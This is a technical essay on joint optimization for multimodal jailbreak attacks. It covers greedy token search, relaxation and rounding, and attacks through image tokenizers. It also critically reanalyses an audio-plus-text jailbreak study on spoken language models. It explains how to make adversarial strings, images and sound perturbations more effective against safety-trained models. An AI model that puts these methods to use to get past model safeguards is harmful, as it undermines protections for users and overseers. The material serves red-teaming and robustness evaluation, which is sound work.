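### From two numbers to many variables

Near a smooth local minimum, a loss with many variables is also approximately quadratic. Its second derivatives form three matrices: P for the first block, Q for the second, and R for the mixed derivatives that link them. Gao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic local convergence analysis of alternating minimization*, works out one sweep on this quadratic. If the second block has error e, the best update of the first leaves an error of −P⁻¹Re. The next update leaves the second block with an error of

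Q⁻¹RᵀP⁻¹Re

Each sweep multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by σ₁, the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹RᵀP⁻¹R. This eigenvalue is below 1 if the loss curves upwards in every direction. Setting P = Q = 1 and R = −r gives σ₁ = r², as in the example.

The online book chapter *Block Relaxation* identifies σ₁ as the largest squared canonical correlation, which is the highest squared correlation between a weighted sum of one group of variables and a weighted sum of another. The strength of interaction therefore depends on R relative to the curvature within each block. A mixed derivative of −1 gives σ₁ = 0.25 when P = 4 and Q = 1, but about 0.83 when P and Q are both 1.1. If the curvature vanishes in some direction, σ₁ can reach 1, and progress can become slower than any fixed rate. In the chapter's example, (x − y)² + x⁴, alternation converges to the minimum, but each sweep eventually removes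 a smaller fraction of the remaining error than the one before.

Peng and Yin show that moving past each block's minimum by a suitable amount can lead to faster convergence than solving each block exactly. If σ₁ = 0.81 and some directions in each block don't interact with the other block, the best fixed step is about 1.39 times as long as the exact one, and the error is eventually multiplied by about 0.39 per sweep. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about 5 sweeps, compared with 22 for exact steps.

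Alternation also has an advantage when one block is much harder to optimize than the other. *Alternating minimization and alternating descent over nonconvex sets* (2017) bounds the error after each sweep using each block's condition number, the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest. If the condition numbers are 2 and 1,000, each sweep multiplies the error by at most about 0.87, because the easier block determines the bound. The speed of simultaneous gradient descent depends on the joint condition number, which is at least 1,000 here, so it could be far slower.

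A red team can't realistically calculate σ₁ for a whole image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so Q alone would have more than 22 billion. σ₁ could also mislead, because it describes the slowest direction, which may have little effect on the attack. For pasting together the separate solutions u and v, the relevant quantity is uᵀRv, which equals Δ exactly in the quadratic model. Four runs of the target model are enough to measure Δ. But Δ = 0 for one pasted pair doesn't rule out a better joint attack, since other directions may still interact.

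### Limits and ceilings can hide the interaction

Suppose neither x nor y may exceed 1 in the quadratic example. At r = 0.9, the joint optimum moves from (10, 10) to (1, 1), where pasting and sequential search also end, so all three methods reach −1.9 despite the strong interaction. A tighter limit can also hide the effect of opposition between the variables. If r = −0.8 and neither variable may exceed 0.5, optimizing one block alone reaches −0.375, while pasting reaches −0.55, which is also the joint optimum. Pasting no longer overshoots because the limit stops each search at 0.5.

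*Block Relaxation* explains that, for constraints in general, only interaction along directions that remain free affects the convergence rate. A pixel held firmly at its limit near the solution has no free direction, so its mixed derivatives no longer affect the rate.

Alternation can still find the best pair when each block has its own limit. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves that exact alternation reaches the optimum of a smooth convex function plus convex terms that each involve only one block. Peng and Vidal note that such a term can represent a limit on its block. But alternation can stall when the blocks share a limit. Suppose r = 0 and x + y may not exceed 1. A search that first sets x to 1 can't raise y above 0, so it stalls at −0.5, even though (0.5, 0.5) gives −0.75. The shared limit means x and y have to be chosen together, although the loss itself doesn't require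 it.

The loss also can't fall below zero. If a string and a signal each lower a loss of 4.6 by 3, the pasted pair can't lower it by 6, so Δ must be at least 1.4. The blocks then look opposed even if both push the model towards the same answer. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that take images and sound. Its experiments swapped the images and recordings between paired items and measured how strongly each model favoured "yes". Changing the recording had less effect when the image already supported "yes", as one would expect near a ceiling. The interaction was smaller than the separate effect of either input in every configuration.

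Success rates are also capped at 100%, so if an image attack alone succeeds on 95% of requests, a joint attack can add at most 5 percentage points, however much it lowers the loss.

### Predictions for real attacks

The quadratic is a local model, and its results are not theorems about language models. *The leapfrog algorithm as nonlinear Gauss-Seidel* (2020) cites a theorem that guarantees this kind of convergence inside some ball around a solution, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the ball. Peng and Vidal add that the usual conditions for a steady rate are hard to verify for nonconvex problems with constraints. An attack may start far from any minimum, and r may change as it moves. Tokens don't move smoothly at all. The model can therefore suggest which schedule should do better and under what conditions, but it can't supply a success rate. It makes four predictions that experiments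 can test:

- Interaction determines the gain. If the best string barely depends on the signal, a joint attack should do no better than separate attacks pasted together. If the blocks reinforce each other, its advantage should grow with the interaction.
- Opposed blocks make pasting harmful. A pasted attack may be weaker than one of its halves. A joint attack should avoid this, but may beat the better half only slightly.
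- When strongly interacting blocks reinforce each other, one sweep is not enough. Returning to each block should keep lowering the loss well after the sequential attack would have stopped. When interaction is weak, later sweeps should add almost nothing.
- Limits and success ceilings can hide all of these effects. A tie between schedules is evidence of weak interaction only if the signal had room to move and the weaker attacks had room to improve.

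## What changes when one half of the problem is a string of tokens?

The quadratic model treats both blocks as numbers that can change by any amount. But an attacker can change a string only by swapping one token for another, so there is no slope that reaches zero at a minimum. The search needs a different test of when it has finished, and the usual tests guarantee less than they seem to.

### Greedy token search is coordinate search

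A string of 20 tokens has 20 coordinates, each of which takes a value from the vocabulary. A search that replaces one token at a time is therefore coordinate descent inside the token block. In its exact form, the attacker holds 19 positions fixed, tries every token in the remaining position, keeps the best, and moves to the next position. The search stops at a single-replacement optimum, a string that no single replacement can improve.

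This condition is weaker than a partial minimum, which requires that no other string, however different, has a lower loss with the current signal. The earlier trap shows the difference if we replace the signal with a second token. If the loss is 2 for the string (0, 0), 3 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0.5 for (1, 1), then changing either token of (0, 0) alone raises the loss, but changing both lowers it. An alternating attack can therefore stop even though another string would break the model with the same signal.

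Greedy coordinate gradient tests only some of the possible single-token replacements. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token string has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 of them. Each step shortlists 256 per position, or 5,120 in total (0.8%), and tests 512 of those. Suppose exactly one replacement on the shortlist lowers the loss. One step has about a 10% chance of finding it, so ten steps from the same string would all miss it more than a third of the time. Even when a run has stopped improving, a single replacement might still lower the loss.

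### Changing several tokens at once

A stricter test changes several positions together. In *A Hybrid Method of Combinatorial Search and Coordinate Descent for Discrete Optimization*, Yuan, Shen and Zheng (2017) define a condition that amounts to block-k optimality, under which no change to any k coordinates improves the objective while the others stay fixed. Since a coordinate may keep its old value, a point that passes the test for k = 2 also passes it for k = 1. When k equals the number of coordinates, only a global optimum passes.

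Their small example has six variables that can take any value, with a small fixed penalty for each one that is non-zero. There are 64 ways to choose which variables are non-zero, and each gives one candidate point. Eleven candidates pass the test for k = 1, two pass for k = 2, and only the global optimum passes for k = 3.

For tokens, the cost of the test grows much faster than it does for yes-or-no choices. These are the counts for a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000:

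| Positions changed (k) | Ways to choose the positions | Strings to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 639,980 |
| 2 | 190 | about 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 1,140 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 1 | about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ |

At a thousand strings per second, testing all single replacements would take about 11 minutes and testing all double replacements about six years.

The algorithm that Yuan and colleagues propose picks k coordinates at each step and searches all their combinations, without testing every other set of positions before it moves. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which are quick to search, but two token positions have about a billion. Picking the coordinates whose individual changes help most made the objective fall quickly, but picking at random generally led to better final solutions, so they recommend a mixture of the two. Their convergence proof assumes a smooth convex function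 with discrete restrictions added, so it doesn't cover a neural network's loss, although the definition of block-k optimality still makes sense there.

An attacker could save time by testing only pairs from the shortlists. That leaves 190 × 256², or about 12.5 million strings, which would take about three and a half hours to test at the same speed. However, the shortlists rank each token by its estimated effect when all the other tokens stay the same. In the two-token trap, each replacement raises the loss on its own, so neither would rank highly, and the attacker might never test the pair that works.

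A stricter test, specific to joint attacks, is whether any single token replacement improves the attack after a new search for the signal that best fits it. At one minute per signal search, checking all 639,980 replacements would take more than 14 months.

### Replacing tokens with mixtures

Continuous relaxation avoids the counting problem by letting the attacker move gradually between tokens. A language model first converts each token v into a vector e(v), called its embedding, and does all its later work on those vectors. The attacker gives every token a score a(v) at each position of the string and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

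w(v) = exp(a(v)) / Σᵤ exp(a(u))

The model then receives the weighted average of the embeddings, Σᵥ w(v) e(v), in place of a single token's embedding. The loss changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can lower it by gradient descent, as with a signal. At the end, the attacker rounds by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position.

A weighted average of token embeddings can lie far from any real embedding. Gumbel-Softmax sampling brings the average closer to one while keeping the gradient. For each token, the attacker draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, adds −log(−log u) to the token's score, divides the sum by a temperature τ, and then computes the weights. The token with the highest noisy score is an exact random draw from the original weights, and a low temperature puts nearly all the new weight on that token.

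Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draws are u = 0.5 for the first and u = 0.8 for the second. The noise raises the second token's score above the first's. The second token's weight becomes 0.67 at a temperature of τ = 1 and 0.999 at τ = 0.1. Over many draws, it would have the higher score 40% of the time, so the search keeps trying tokens that don't currently have the largest weight. A drawback of lowering the temperature is that once one token has almost all the weight, small changes to the scores barely alter the mixture and the gradient usually becomes tiny.

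Rounding the result of a relaxed search to real tokens can undo everything the search gained. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and 1, and the loss is 4z² + 0.1, where z is the embedding that reaches the model. The relaxed search can mix the tokens equally, which gives z = 0 and a loss of 0.1, so the model begins with the target opening about 90% of the time. But no text can produce that mixture, and rounding to either token raises the loss to 4.1 and lowers the probability to less than 2%.

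This gap arises because the loss of an average embedding differs from the average of the losses. The gap disappears at the optimum if the attacker treats the weights as probabilities, draws the token at each position independently, and minimizes the average loss over the resulting strings. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the best mixture is no better than the best string. The relaxed version of the trap used this kind of average. But computing the average exactly requires running the model on every possible string, so an attacker has to estimate it. One way is to feed Gumbel-Softmax mixtures into the model, but this brings back some of the gap.

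### What can a relaxed search prove?

Every real string is also a mixture, with a weight of one on a single token at each position. If the relaxed problem allows all such mixtures, nesting gives

lowest relaxed loss ≤ lowest loss of any real string

for the same signal limits. Relaxation therefore has two uses. An attacker can use it as a heuristic, running the relaxed search, rounding the result and testing the string on the model. An evaluator could use it as a bound. If someone proved that no mixture and no allowed signal bring the loss below 4.6, then no string could make the model begin with the target opening more than about 1% of the time.

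The bound depends on the true relaxed optimum, which a gradient search doesn't supply. *Block Coordinate Descent Methods for Structured Nonconvex Optimization with Nonseparable Constraints* (Yuan, Yuan and Sun, 2024) describes convex relaxation as a way to bound the optimal value and judge how far a candidate solution could be from it. This works because a solver can find the global optimum of a convex problem, or at least a proven lower limit on it, but the relaxed loss of a language model isn't convex. A gradient search that ends at a loss of 5 shows only that the relaxed optimum is 5 or lower, and a real string could still have a loss of 0.5. A failed relaxed search therefore proves nothing about token attacks unless the evaluator can also show that the search came close to the relaxed optimum.

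A correct bound can still be too loose to be useful. In the example with embeddings −1 and 1, the relaxed optimum is 0.1, but no real token gets below 4.1. We can't tell from a bound that low whether strong token attacks exist, although a high bound would rule them out. Either way, the bound applies only to the chosen target opening.

### How rounding stalls, and what restarts it

An attacker could alternate between rounding the mixture to a string and searching for a good mixture near that string, rather than relying on one final rounding. Feasibility pumps, the integer-optimization methods described earlier, alternate in the same way.

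An alternating search can stall even with a single variable. Suppose x must be a whole number between 0.4 and 1, so the only solution is 1, and the search starts at 0.4. Rounding gives 0. The nearest point to 0 between 0.4 and 1 is 0.4, which rounds to 0 again. These two points are a partial minimum of the distance between them, so the distance never falls below 0.4.

A random perturbation may change the rounded value from 0 to 1. The nearest allowed value is then 1 itself, and the search succeeds. Geissler and colleagues instead increase the penalty for repeatedly rounding a variable in the same direction. At first, the penalty is 0.4 for rounding 0.4 down and 0.6 for rounding it up. If the penalty for rounding down doubles to 0.8 after the stall, the search rounds up and finds the solution.

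On one larger problem, the total distance from whole numbers fell until the search stalled, jumped when the penalties rose, and then fell again. Each stall came after three to six rounds, and the search found a solution after 295 rounds. On 84 standard linear problems, the penalty method found a valid point for about 90% within an hour. The feasibility pump in the solver SCIP found one for slightly more than 75%, but was faster on almost all of them. On 889 problems that also included nonlinear functions, the penalty method found a valid point for 72.2%.

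Both remedies would also work with tokens. The attacker can replace a few tokens at random after a stall, or add a growing penalty for mixtures far from any real token. But the success rates don't carry over. In a linear problem, a pump can find the nearest allowed point exactly. Geissler and colleagues note that this is generally impossible with nonconvex constraints, and an attack on a neural network has the same difficulty.

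### Which pixels to change, and by how much

Attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, also pose a mixed problem, because the choice of pixels is discrete and the new colours are continuous. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from a 32 by 32 image.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the perturbation as the product of a mask, which is one for the chosen pixels and zero elsewhere, and a set of colour changes for the whole image. They relax the mask by giving every pixel a continuous score and selecting the pixels with the highest scores. The selection step has no useful gradient, so they leave it out when they compute the gradient for the scores. The attack updates the mask scores and colour changes simultaneously, using gradients computed from the same starting point.

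A small change in the scores usually leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, so the mask stays the same and the search gets stuck. If the mask hasn't changed for three consecutive steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, the method restarts only the discrete block by drawing new random scores and keeping the colour changes.

Zhong and Liu measured what each part contributes by adding the parts one at a time to a simpler attack on the same image classifier. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

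| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on the perturbation as a whole | 49.4% |
| Separate mask and colour changes | 58.0% |
| Continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
| New random scores after a stall | 18.1% |

Splitting the problem into two blocks made the attack weaker at first. The attack became stronger only when the discrete block had both a relaxation and a way to escape stalls. An evaluator who tried only the second version would have judged the classifier more than three times as robust as it was against the last version.

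Even the full method can badly overestimate robustness. Zhong and Liu trained one classifier against their own attack, and its robust accuracy under that attack was then 75.9%. Under Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, the same classifier's robust accuracy was 36.2%. Both attacks could change 20 pixels and run for up to 10,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer point towards attacks that would succeed.

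Random search is sometimes weaker than gradient search. On a classifier trained against a different kind of perturbation, random search left robust accuracy at 25.0%, while gradient search lowered it to 17.9%. Random search also became much weaker with fewer than about a hundred iterations. Zhong and Liu therefore combine the two and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. The same precaution makes sense for token searches, since a relaxed search and a search over real replacements can fail for different reasons.

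### When the image becomes tokens too

Some models convert images into tokens before processing them, so the signal half of the problem becomes discrete as well. As Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, an encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The attacker can still change the pixels by tiny amounts, but the rest of the model receives the same tokens until a vector crosses the boundary between two codebook entries. The loss is flat between boundaries and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

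If each step is exact, the alternating search is still guaranteed to stop at a partial minimum. Images can produce only finitely many token lists, so every string has a best signal and the argument for finite sets still applies. However, the attacker loses the gradient search that came close to an exact signal step with little computation.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, an open model from Meta that represents each image with 1,024 tokens. Trying token replacements directly would take a lot of computation, because the 16,384 possible tokens in their set-up allow about 16.8 million single replacements and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ double ones. They instead restored the gradient with what they call a tokenizer shortcut, a small neural network trained to approximate the quantizer smoothly. They optimized the image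 through that network, with no limit on how distorted it could become.

The shortcut has two versions. The embedding shortcut outputs a vector directly, which need not resemble any token. The one-hot shortcut outputs weights over the real tokens, as in the relaxation of text. On 80 harmful requests, with a separate image for each, the two attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate while the shortcut stayed in place, 70.0% for embedding and 71.3% for one-hot. When the same images went through the real tokenizer, the success rate fell to 0% for the embedding shortcut and 47.5% for the one-hot shortcut.

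Whether the image attacks outperform the text attack also depends on rounding. Through the real tokenizer, Rando and colleagues' better image attack succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% for greedy coordinate gradient, the text attack, which used real tokens. They conclude that their images outperform the text attack, but that comparison uses the images' success rate through the shortcut. They estimate that the images needed about a third as much computation.

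The one-hot shortcut was also sensitive to the temperature used to spread its weights:

| Temperature | Success through the real tokenizer | Success through the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 7.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 25.6% |

Rando and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1, the shortcut put almost all the weight on one token and the gradients for the other tokens vanished. At 8 and above, most or all of the successes disappeared with the real tokenizer, as one would expect if the mixtures were too far from any single token. At 4, the attack succeeded slightly more often with the real tokenizer than with the shortcut, so a relaxed search's success rate isn't an upper limit on the success rate after rounding. An evaluator who tried only temperatures of 1 and 10 would have reported that the attack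 never works on the real model.

A different approximation removes the rounding gap. With a straight-through estimator, the attacker runs the model on the real tokens and treats the quantizer as passing vectors through unchanged only when computing the gradient. Each loss is therefore measured on a real image, and only the direction of the next step is approximate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used this method against FuseLIP, a model that represents images and text together, and turning the image into tokens gave the model almost no protection. Its average accuracy on four classification and retrieval tasks fell from 77.3% to 4.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, and to 0.6% at 4 levels.

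An attacker can work with the image encoder alone. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used it to push the vectors away from their original values before quantization, and this was often nearly as effective as attacking the whole classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) found that the number of tokens an attack changes is a poor measure of the damage it does. They ran two attacks on MedITok, a tokenizer for medical images, and each changed about 99% of the tokens. The first stopped pushing a vector once its token had changed, while the second kept pushing and moved the vectors about twice as far. They scored a classifier that reads the tokens by how well it ranks diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score was 0.919 without an attack, 0.868 under the first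 attack and 0.239 under the second.

Neighbouring image tokens apparently carry similar information, so replacing one with its neighbour does little harm. A test of single replacements could therefore pass for the image half of a joint attack even where larger changes would succeed. The loss also has to match how the system uses the tokens. Loughzali and colleagues trained their perturbations on a classifier that reads the image rebuilt from the tokens. That classifier failed almost completely, but the one that reads the tokens directly kept most of its accuracy.

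These results bear on defences that rely on quantization. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds codebooks to a vision-language model, partly to block the gradients that image attacks follow, and reports that the model withstood 98.4% of jailbreak attacks on average. The model also checks images for harmful content, so its robustness doesn't depend on quantization alone. But blocking gradients is weak evidence of robustness, because FuseLIP's quantizer also blocks them and a straight-through attack still defeated it. An adaptive attack on such a defence has to approximate the gradient through the codebooks and then score every candidate with the actual codebooks.

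## Did attacking sound and text together beat attacking each alone?

Spoken language models allow a fairly direct test of the four predictions because they take both recorded sound and typed text. Krishnan and colleagues attacked the text alone, the sound alone, one and then the other, and both in alternation. Joint attacks generally succeeded more often than attacks on a single input, sometimes by a wide margin. It is much less clear how much of that gain came from coordinating the two searches.

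### The experiment

The study covered four open models: Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2 Audio, Qwen2.5 Omni and Gemma 3N. The model received each forbidden request as text, followed by a string of tokens that the attacker could change, along with an unrelated recording. The four recordings were an audiobook reading, a man speaking on the telephone, a woman speaking on the telephone, and a piece of music.

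Krishnan and colleagues built each attack on eight requests and tested it on 480 others, so the same string and altered recording had to work on requests not used in the search. They repeated everything with five random seeds. The model answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, so repeated attempts could not raise the success rate. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text, and phrase matching gave the same trends. One of the Gemma 3N responses listed as a success first agrees, then warns that the conduct is illegal and describes it only in general terms.

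The joint attack, JAMA (Joint Audio-text Multimodal Attack), starts from a random perturbation of the signal and runs for 1,000 rounds. Each round takes one projected gradient step on the sound, then uses greedy coordinate gradient to replace one token, scoring 32 candidate strings against the new sound. The attack therefore switches between sound and text after every step. It keeps the sound-text pair with the lowest loss. The text-only baseline sets the recording to zero, the sound-only baseline leaves out the string, and both run for 1,000 steps.

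The step length and the limit on the sound follow *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025), which found sound perturbations that work across requests, tasks and recordings. No entry of the recording may change by more than 0.001, and each step has a length of 0.01, spread over the whole recording. At 16,000 entries per second, four seconds of sound has 64,000 entries, so one step moves a typical entry by about 0.00004, or 4% of the limit. Such an entry takes about 25 steps to move from zero to its limit, and the token search makes 25 replacements in that time. Neither block's step is close to the exact one that the theory assumes.

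### How large was the gain?

Krishnan and colleagues report that JAMA succeeded 1.5 to 10 times as often as attacks on one input. These multiples depend heavily on how well the single-input attack already worked. For the longest strings with a published text-only rate, the room for improvement was:

| Model | Tokens in the string | Text-only success | Largest possible gain | Largest possible multiple |
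|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 Audio | 16 | 90.9% | 9.1 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni | 16 | 59% | 41 points | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3N | 64 | 3.0% | 97 points | 33 |

No attack on Qwen2 Audio could succeed 1.5 times as often as the 16-token text attack. A multiple that high on this model must come from shorter strings or from a comparison with the sound-only attack, which was consistently weaker than the text attack. A low baseline also makes the multiple unstable. A joint attack that succeeded 30% of the time would be 10 times as successful as a text attack at 3%, but 15 times as successful as one at 2%.

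On the two Qwen models, sound mostly strengthened a text attack that already worked. The joint attack succeeded on nearly every request with 16 tokens, but the gains were clearest with strings of 4 or 8 tokens. On Gemma 3N, text alone almost never worked and sound alone had little effect, but combining a string of moderate length with four or eight seconds of altered music succeeded noticeably more often than either alone.

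Attacks on Gemma 3N were strong only with music. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that music may help because it covers a wider range of frequencies than a voice, and that the meaning of recorded speech may interfere with the model's compliance. But they used only one piece of music, so the advantage could be specific to that recording.

Explanations based on frequency also need careful controls. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one frequency band at a time from a sound attack on Qwen2 Audio. With eight standard bands, a band's importance closely followed its share of the perturbation's energy (rank correlation 0.95). When they redrew the bands to contain equal energy, the attack succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time after they removed any one band. The apparent importance of particular frequencies therefore depended largely on where they drew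 the band boundaries.

Longer recordings generally helped too. An eight-second recording gives the attacker twice as many entries to change as a four-second one, with the same limit on each entry.

### Did the two inputs interact?

The first prediction was that the gain from joint search depends on interaction. Krishnan and colleagues see interaction in cases where a short string and a weak sound perturbation each fail alone but succeed together. That pattern can also arise without interaction. Suppose an attack succeeds when the loss is below 1, and the loss starts at 5. The string lowers it by 2.5 and the sound by 2. Each fails alone, but together they lower the loss to 0.5. The effects add up, so Δ is zero, and a red team could have found the two halves separately.

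Pasting together a string and a sound from separate searches would have tested this, but the study reports no such attack. Its comparison with single-input attacks therefore can't separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of having a second input to change. The study also doesn't directly test the second prediction, that pasting can do harm when the blocks oppose each other.

The recording itself may also contribute. In early experiments, Krishnan and colleagues added random noise to hand-written text jailbreaks on Qwen2 Audio. The noise raised the success rate without being optimized, and longer noise worked better. It had no effect on other models, such as Gemini. The text-only baseline has no recording, so it can't show how much of JAMA's gain comes from merely having sound. An optimized text string paired with the unaltered recording would have been a better control.

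### Was one sweep enough?

The sequential version, SAMA (Sequential Audio-text Multimodal Attack), first runs 1,000 token updates without sound. It then freezes the best string, adds the recording and runs 1,000 sound updates. The text and the sound each get as many updates as in JAMA, but the search never returns to the text.

SAMA's success rate was about 10 points lower than JAMA's on average. The gap narrowed as the strings grew longer, and the two attacks performed similarly when both the string and the recording were long enough. With an 8-token string and a four-second recording, SAMA needed between a sixth and a quarter of JAMA's computing time. JAMA spends most of its computing time scoring candidate strings, and each candidate takes longer to score when the model must also process a recording.

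This is one sweep in the theory's sense, except that SAMA's token search runs with no recording at all. In the quadratic example, the first search holds the other block at its starting value. Adding the recording in SAMA therefore changes the loss before the attacker has altered the audio. The 10-point gap could come from never returning to the text, from choosing the text without the recording, or from both. Running the token search with the unaltered recording present would separate the two causes.

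The third prediction was that later sweeps should matter a lot when the blocks strongly reinforce each other. An average drop of 10 points in success rate is modest compared with the quadratic example at r = 0.9, where the sequential attack achieved less than a quarter of the possible reduction in loss. The published loss curves also end at similar values for the two attacks. Both results suggest that interaction was weak or moderate in the settings where the curves meet, although success rates and reductions in loss are not on the same scale.

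The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 100% ceiling on success rates can produce it. If adding sound does not weaken a text attack that already succeeds on 90.9% of requests, SAMA can trail JAMA by at most 9.1 points, however strongly the inputs interact. The Qwen2.5 Omni results are more informative, since the text attack left 41 points to gain. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with another speech model, LLaMA-Omni. Their judge counted 41% of responses as harmful before the attack and 61% after it, which left too little room to measure what each frequency band contributed.

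These experiments fit the fourth prediction, that limits and ceilings can hide the effects of coordination. In their first runs on Qwen2 Audio and Gemma 3N, Krishnan and colleagues found little or no benefit from the joint attack. On Qwen2 Audio, they suspected the text was overpowering the sound, and the joint attack gained an advantage once they shortened the text strings. On Gemma 3N, no string length helped, but longer recordings did. They concluded that combining the attacks helped most when neither could easily break the model alone.

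The researchers disclose that they chose these lengths partly by looking for settings in which the joint attack worked. The tenfold gain therefore shows what can happen under favourable conditions, and a red team that picked its lengths in advance should expect a smaller gain.

### When the sequential attack won

SAMA occasionally did better than JAMA. On Gemma 3N with the telephone recordings, it led by 20 points in the best settings. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the text and sound gradients conflicted, but they leave the question open.

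Opposition between the blocks cannot fully explain the result. The joint search space includes every pair SAMA can produce, so the best joint pair has a loss at least as low as SAMA's. JAMA may have missed a pair with a lower loss, for example by settling near a partial minimum that SAMA's path avoided. It may also have reached an equally low loss with a pair that worked less well on the test requests, since the search used only eight requests and optimized only for the opening of the answer.

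Comparing the final losses on Gemma 3N would help distinguish these explanations. If JAMA started from SAMA's final pair, kept the best pair found, and still did worse, the cause would have to be the gap between the training loss and success on new requests.

### What the gradients show

Krishnan and colleagues designed SAMA after noticing that JAMA's loss curve looked like the text-only curve at first and like the sound-only curve later. The text-only loss fell steeply and levelled off within a few hundred steps, while the sound lowered it more slowly and steadily. They also compared the gradients of the two blocks through the ratio

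ρ = (‖∇ₛL‖ / Nₛ) / (‖∇_d L‖ / N_d)

where the numerator is the size of the gradient for the token representations divided by their number of entries, and the denominator is the same quantity for the sound. The ratio was high early in the run and then fell. They concluded that the joint attack optimizes the text first.

The ratio ρ does not measure how much each block contributed to the attack. Token representations and sound entries have different units, so rescaling either one would change ρ without changing the attack. The updates also ignore the size of the gradient, because sound steps have a fixed length and the token search uses gradients only to rank replacements. A large text gradient therefore doesn't mean that the text moved further or that replacing a token lowered the loss more.

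The loss curves are better evidence for the order because they track the quantity the attack minimizes. Recording the loss after each sound step and each token step would be more direct. A running total of the changes from each type of step would then show how much each lowered the loss, and when.

### Separate clusters without separate causes

In the second analysis, Krishnan and colleagues recorded the models' last-layer internal representation, a long list of numbers, for finished joint attacks under four conditions: no attack, the full attack, the string without the sound perturbation, and the sound perturbation without the string. In the strongest settings, the four conditions formed separate groups. A linear classifier told them apart with 99% accuracy using two combined dimensions. On Qwen2.5 Omni, the groups were further apart in a setting with a 79% success rate than in one with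 49%. The researchers conclude that the two inputs act on partly independent "jailbreak spaces".

Part of their evidence is a set of plots made with t-SNE, which arranges long lists of numbers as points on a page. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that such plots can contain two clear clusters even when the original points are almost equally far apart. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) gives an example where the plot shows two real clusters but loses the structure within each. The classifier did not use the plots, so the separation itself is probably real.

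What it means is another matter. The four conditions have different inputs, and a classifier may only be detecting whether the string or the altered sound is present. A harmless string could form its own group as well. Suppose the string always moves the representation by a and the sound by b, with no interaction. The four groups are then centred on

h, h + a, h + b, h + a + b

These points are the corners of a parallelogram, so they lie in a plane, and two dimensions are enough to separate the groups if they are compact. The 99% accuracy is therefore expected if the two inputs do not interact in the representation, but it doesn't rule out interaction.

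Sound alone moved the representation further than text alone, and in the weaker settings the full attack lay close to the sound-only group. The sum h + a + b would also lie there if b, the shift from sound, were much larger than a, the shift from text. Yet sound alone was the weaker attack, so how far an input moves the representation is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Krishnan and colleagues also found no clear separation between the joint attacks that succeeded and those that failed.

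In their audit of the sound attack, Chen and colleagues found that, after adjusting for each band's energy, the bands that changed the model's internal representation more were also more important to the attack. This link was stronger in later layers. But a classifier that used only the input detected attacks just as well as one that used the internal representations. In a test on 12 requests, replacing the representation one layer at a time didn't show which layer caused the jailbreak.

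Calculating Δ requires the loss in all four conditions. If Krishnan and colleagues had reported these losses, readers could tell whether the finished string and sound reinforced or opposed each other. The four conditions also include the missing control, an optimized string with the unaltered recording.

### A weak text search can make sound look stronger

Krishnan and colleagues shortlisted 16 replacements for each position and tested 32 candidates per step, while the original greedy coordinate gradient shortlisted 256 and tested 512. Even with twice as many steps, their search tried an eighth as many strings per run.

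The text search was least thorough for the longest strings. Each step tests an eighth of the 256 shortlisted replacements with 16 tokens, but only about 3% of the 1,024 with 64 tokens. Over 1,000 steps, each of the 64 positions changes only about 16 times on average. The 3.0% success rate on Gemma 3N therefore shows only that a fairly weak text attack rarely worked, and adding sound might have helped less if the text search had been stronger.

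Longer strings can also fail because they fit the training requests too closely, a possibility that *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) raises for strings meant to work on many inputs. It also reports that greedy coordinate gradient can keep running without lowering the loss. In Krishnan and colleagues' study, the text-only search levelled off after a few hundred steps but continued to step 1,000 without a restart. The joint search could still make progress by changing the sound.

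Dividing the same number of steps differently can make a text search much more successful. Xiao and colleagues replaced one 500-step text search against Llama-2 with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued four of the resulting strings for 50 steps each. The total was still 500 steps, but the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, partly because a selection rule gave extra weight to the hardest requests. This 1.8-fold increase is larger than the smallest gain that Krishnan and colleagues report for adding sound. A change to the text search alone can therefore produce a 1.5-fold gain over a single greedy run. However, the models and judges differ, so this doesn't show that a better text search would have matched JAMA.

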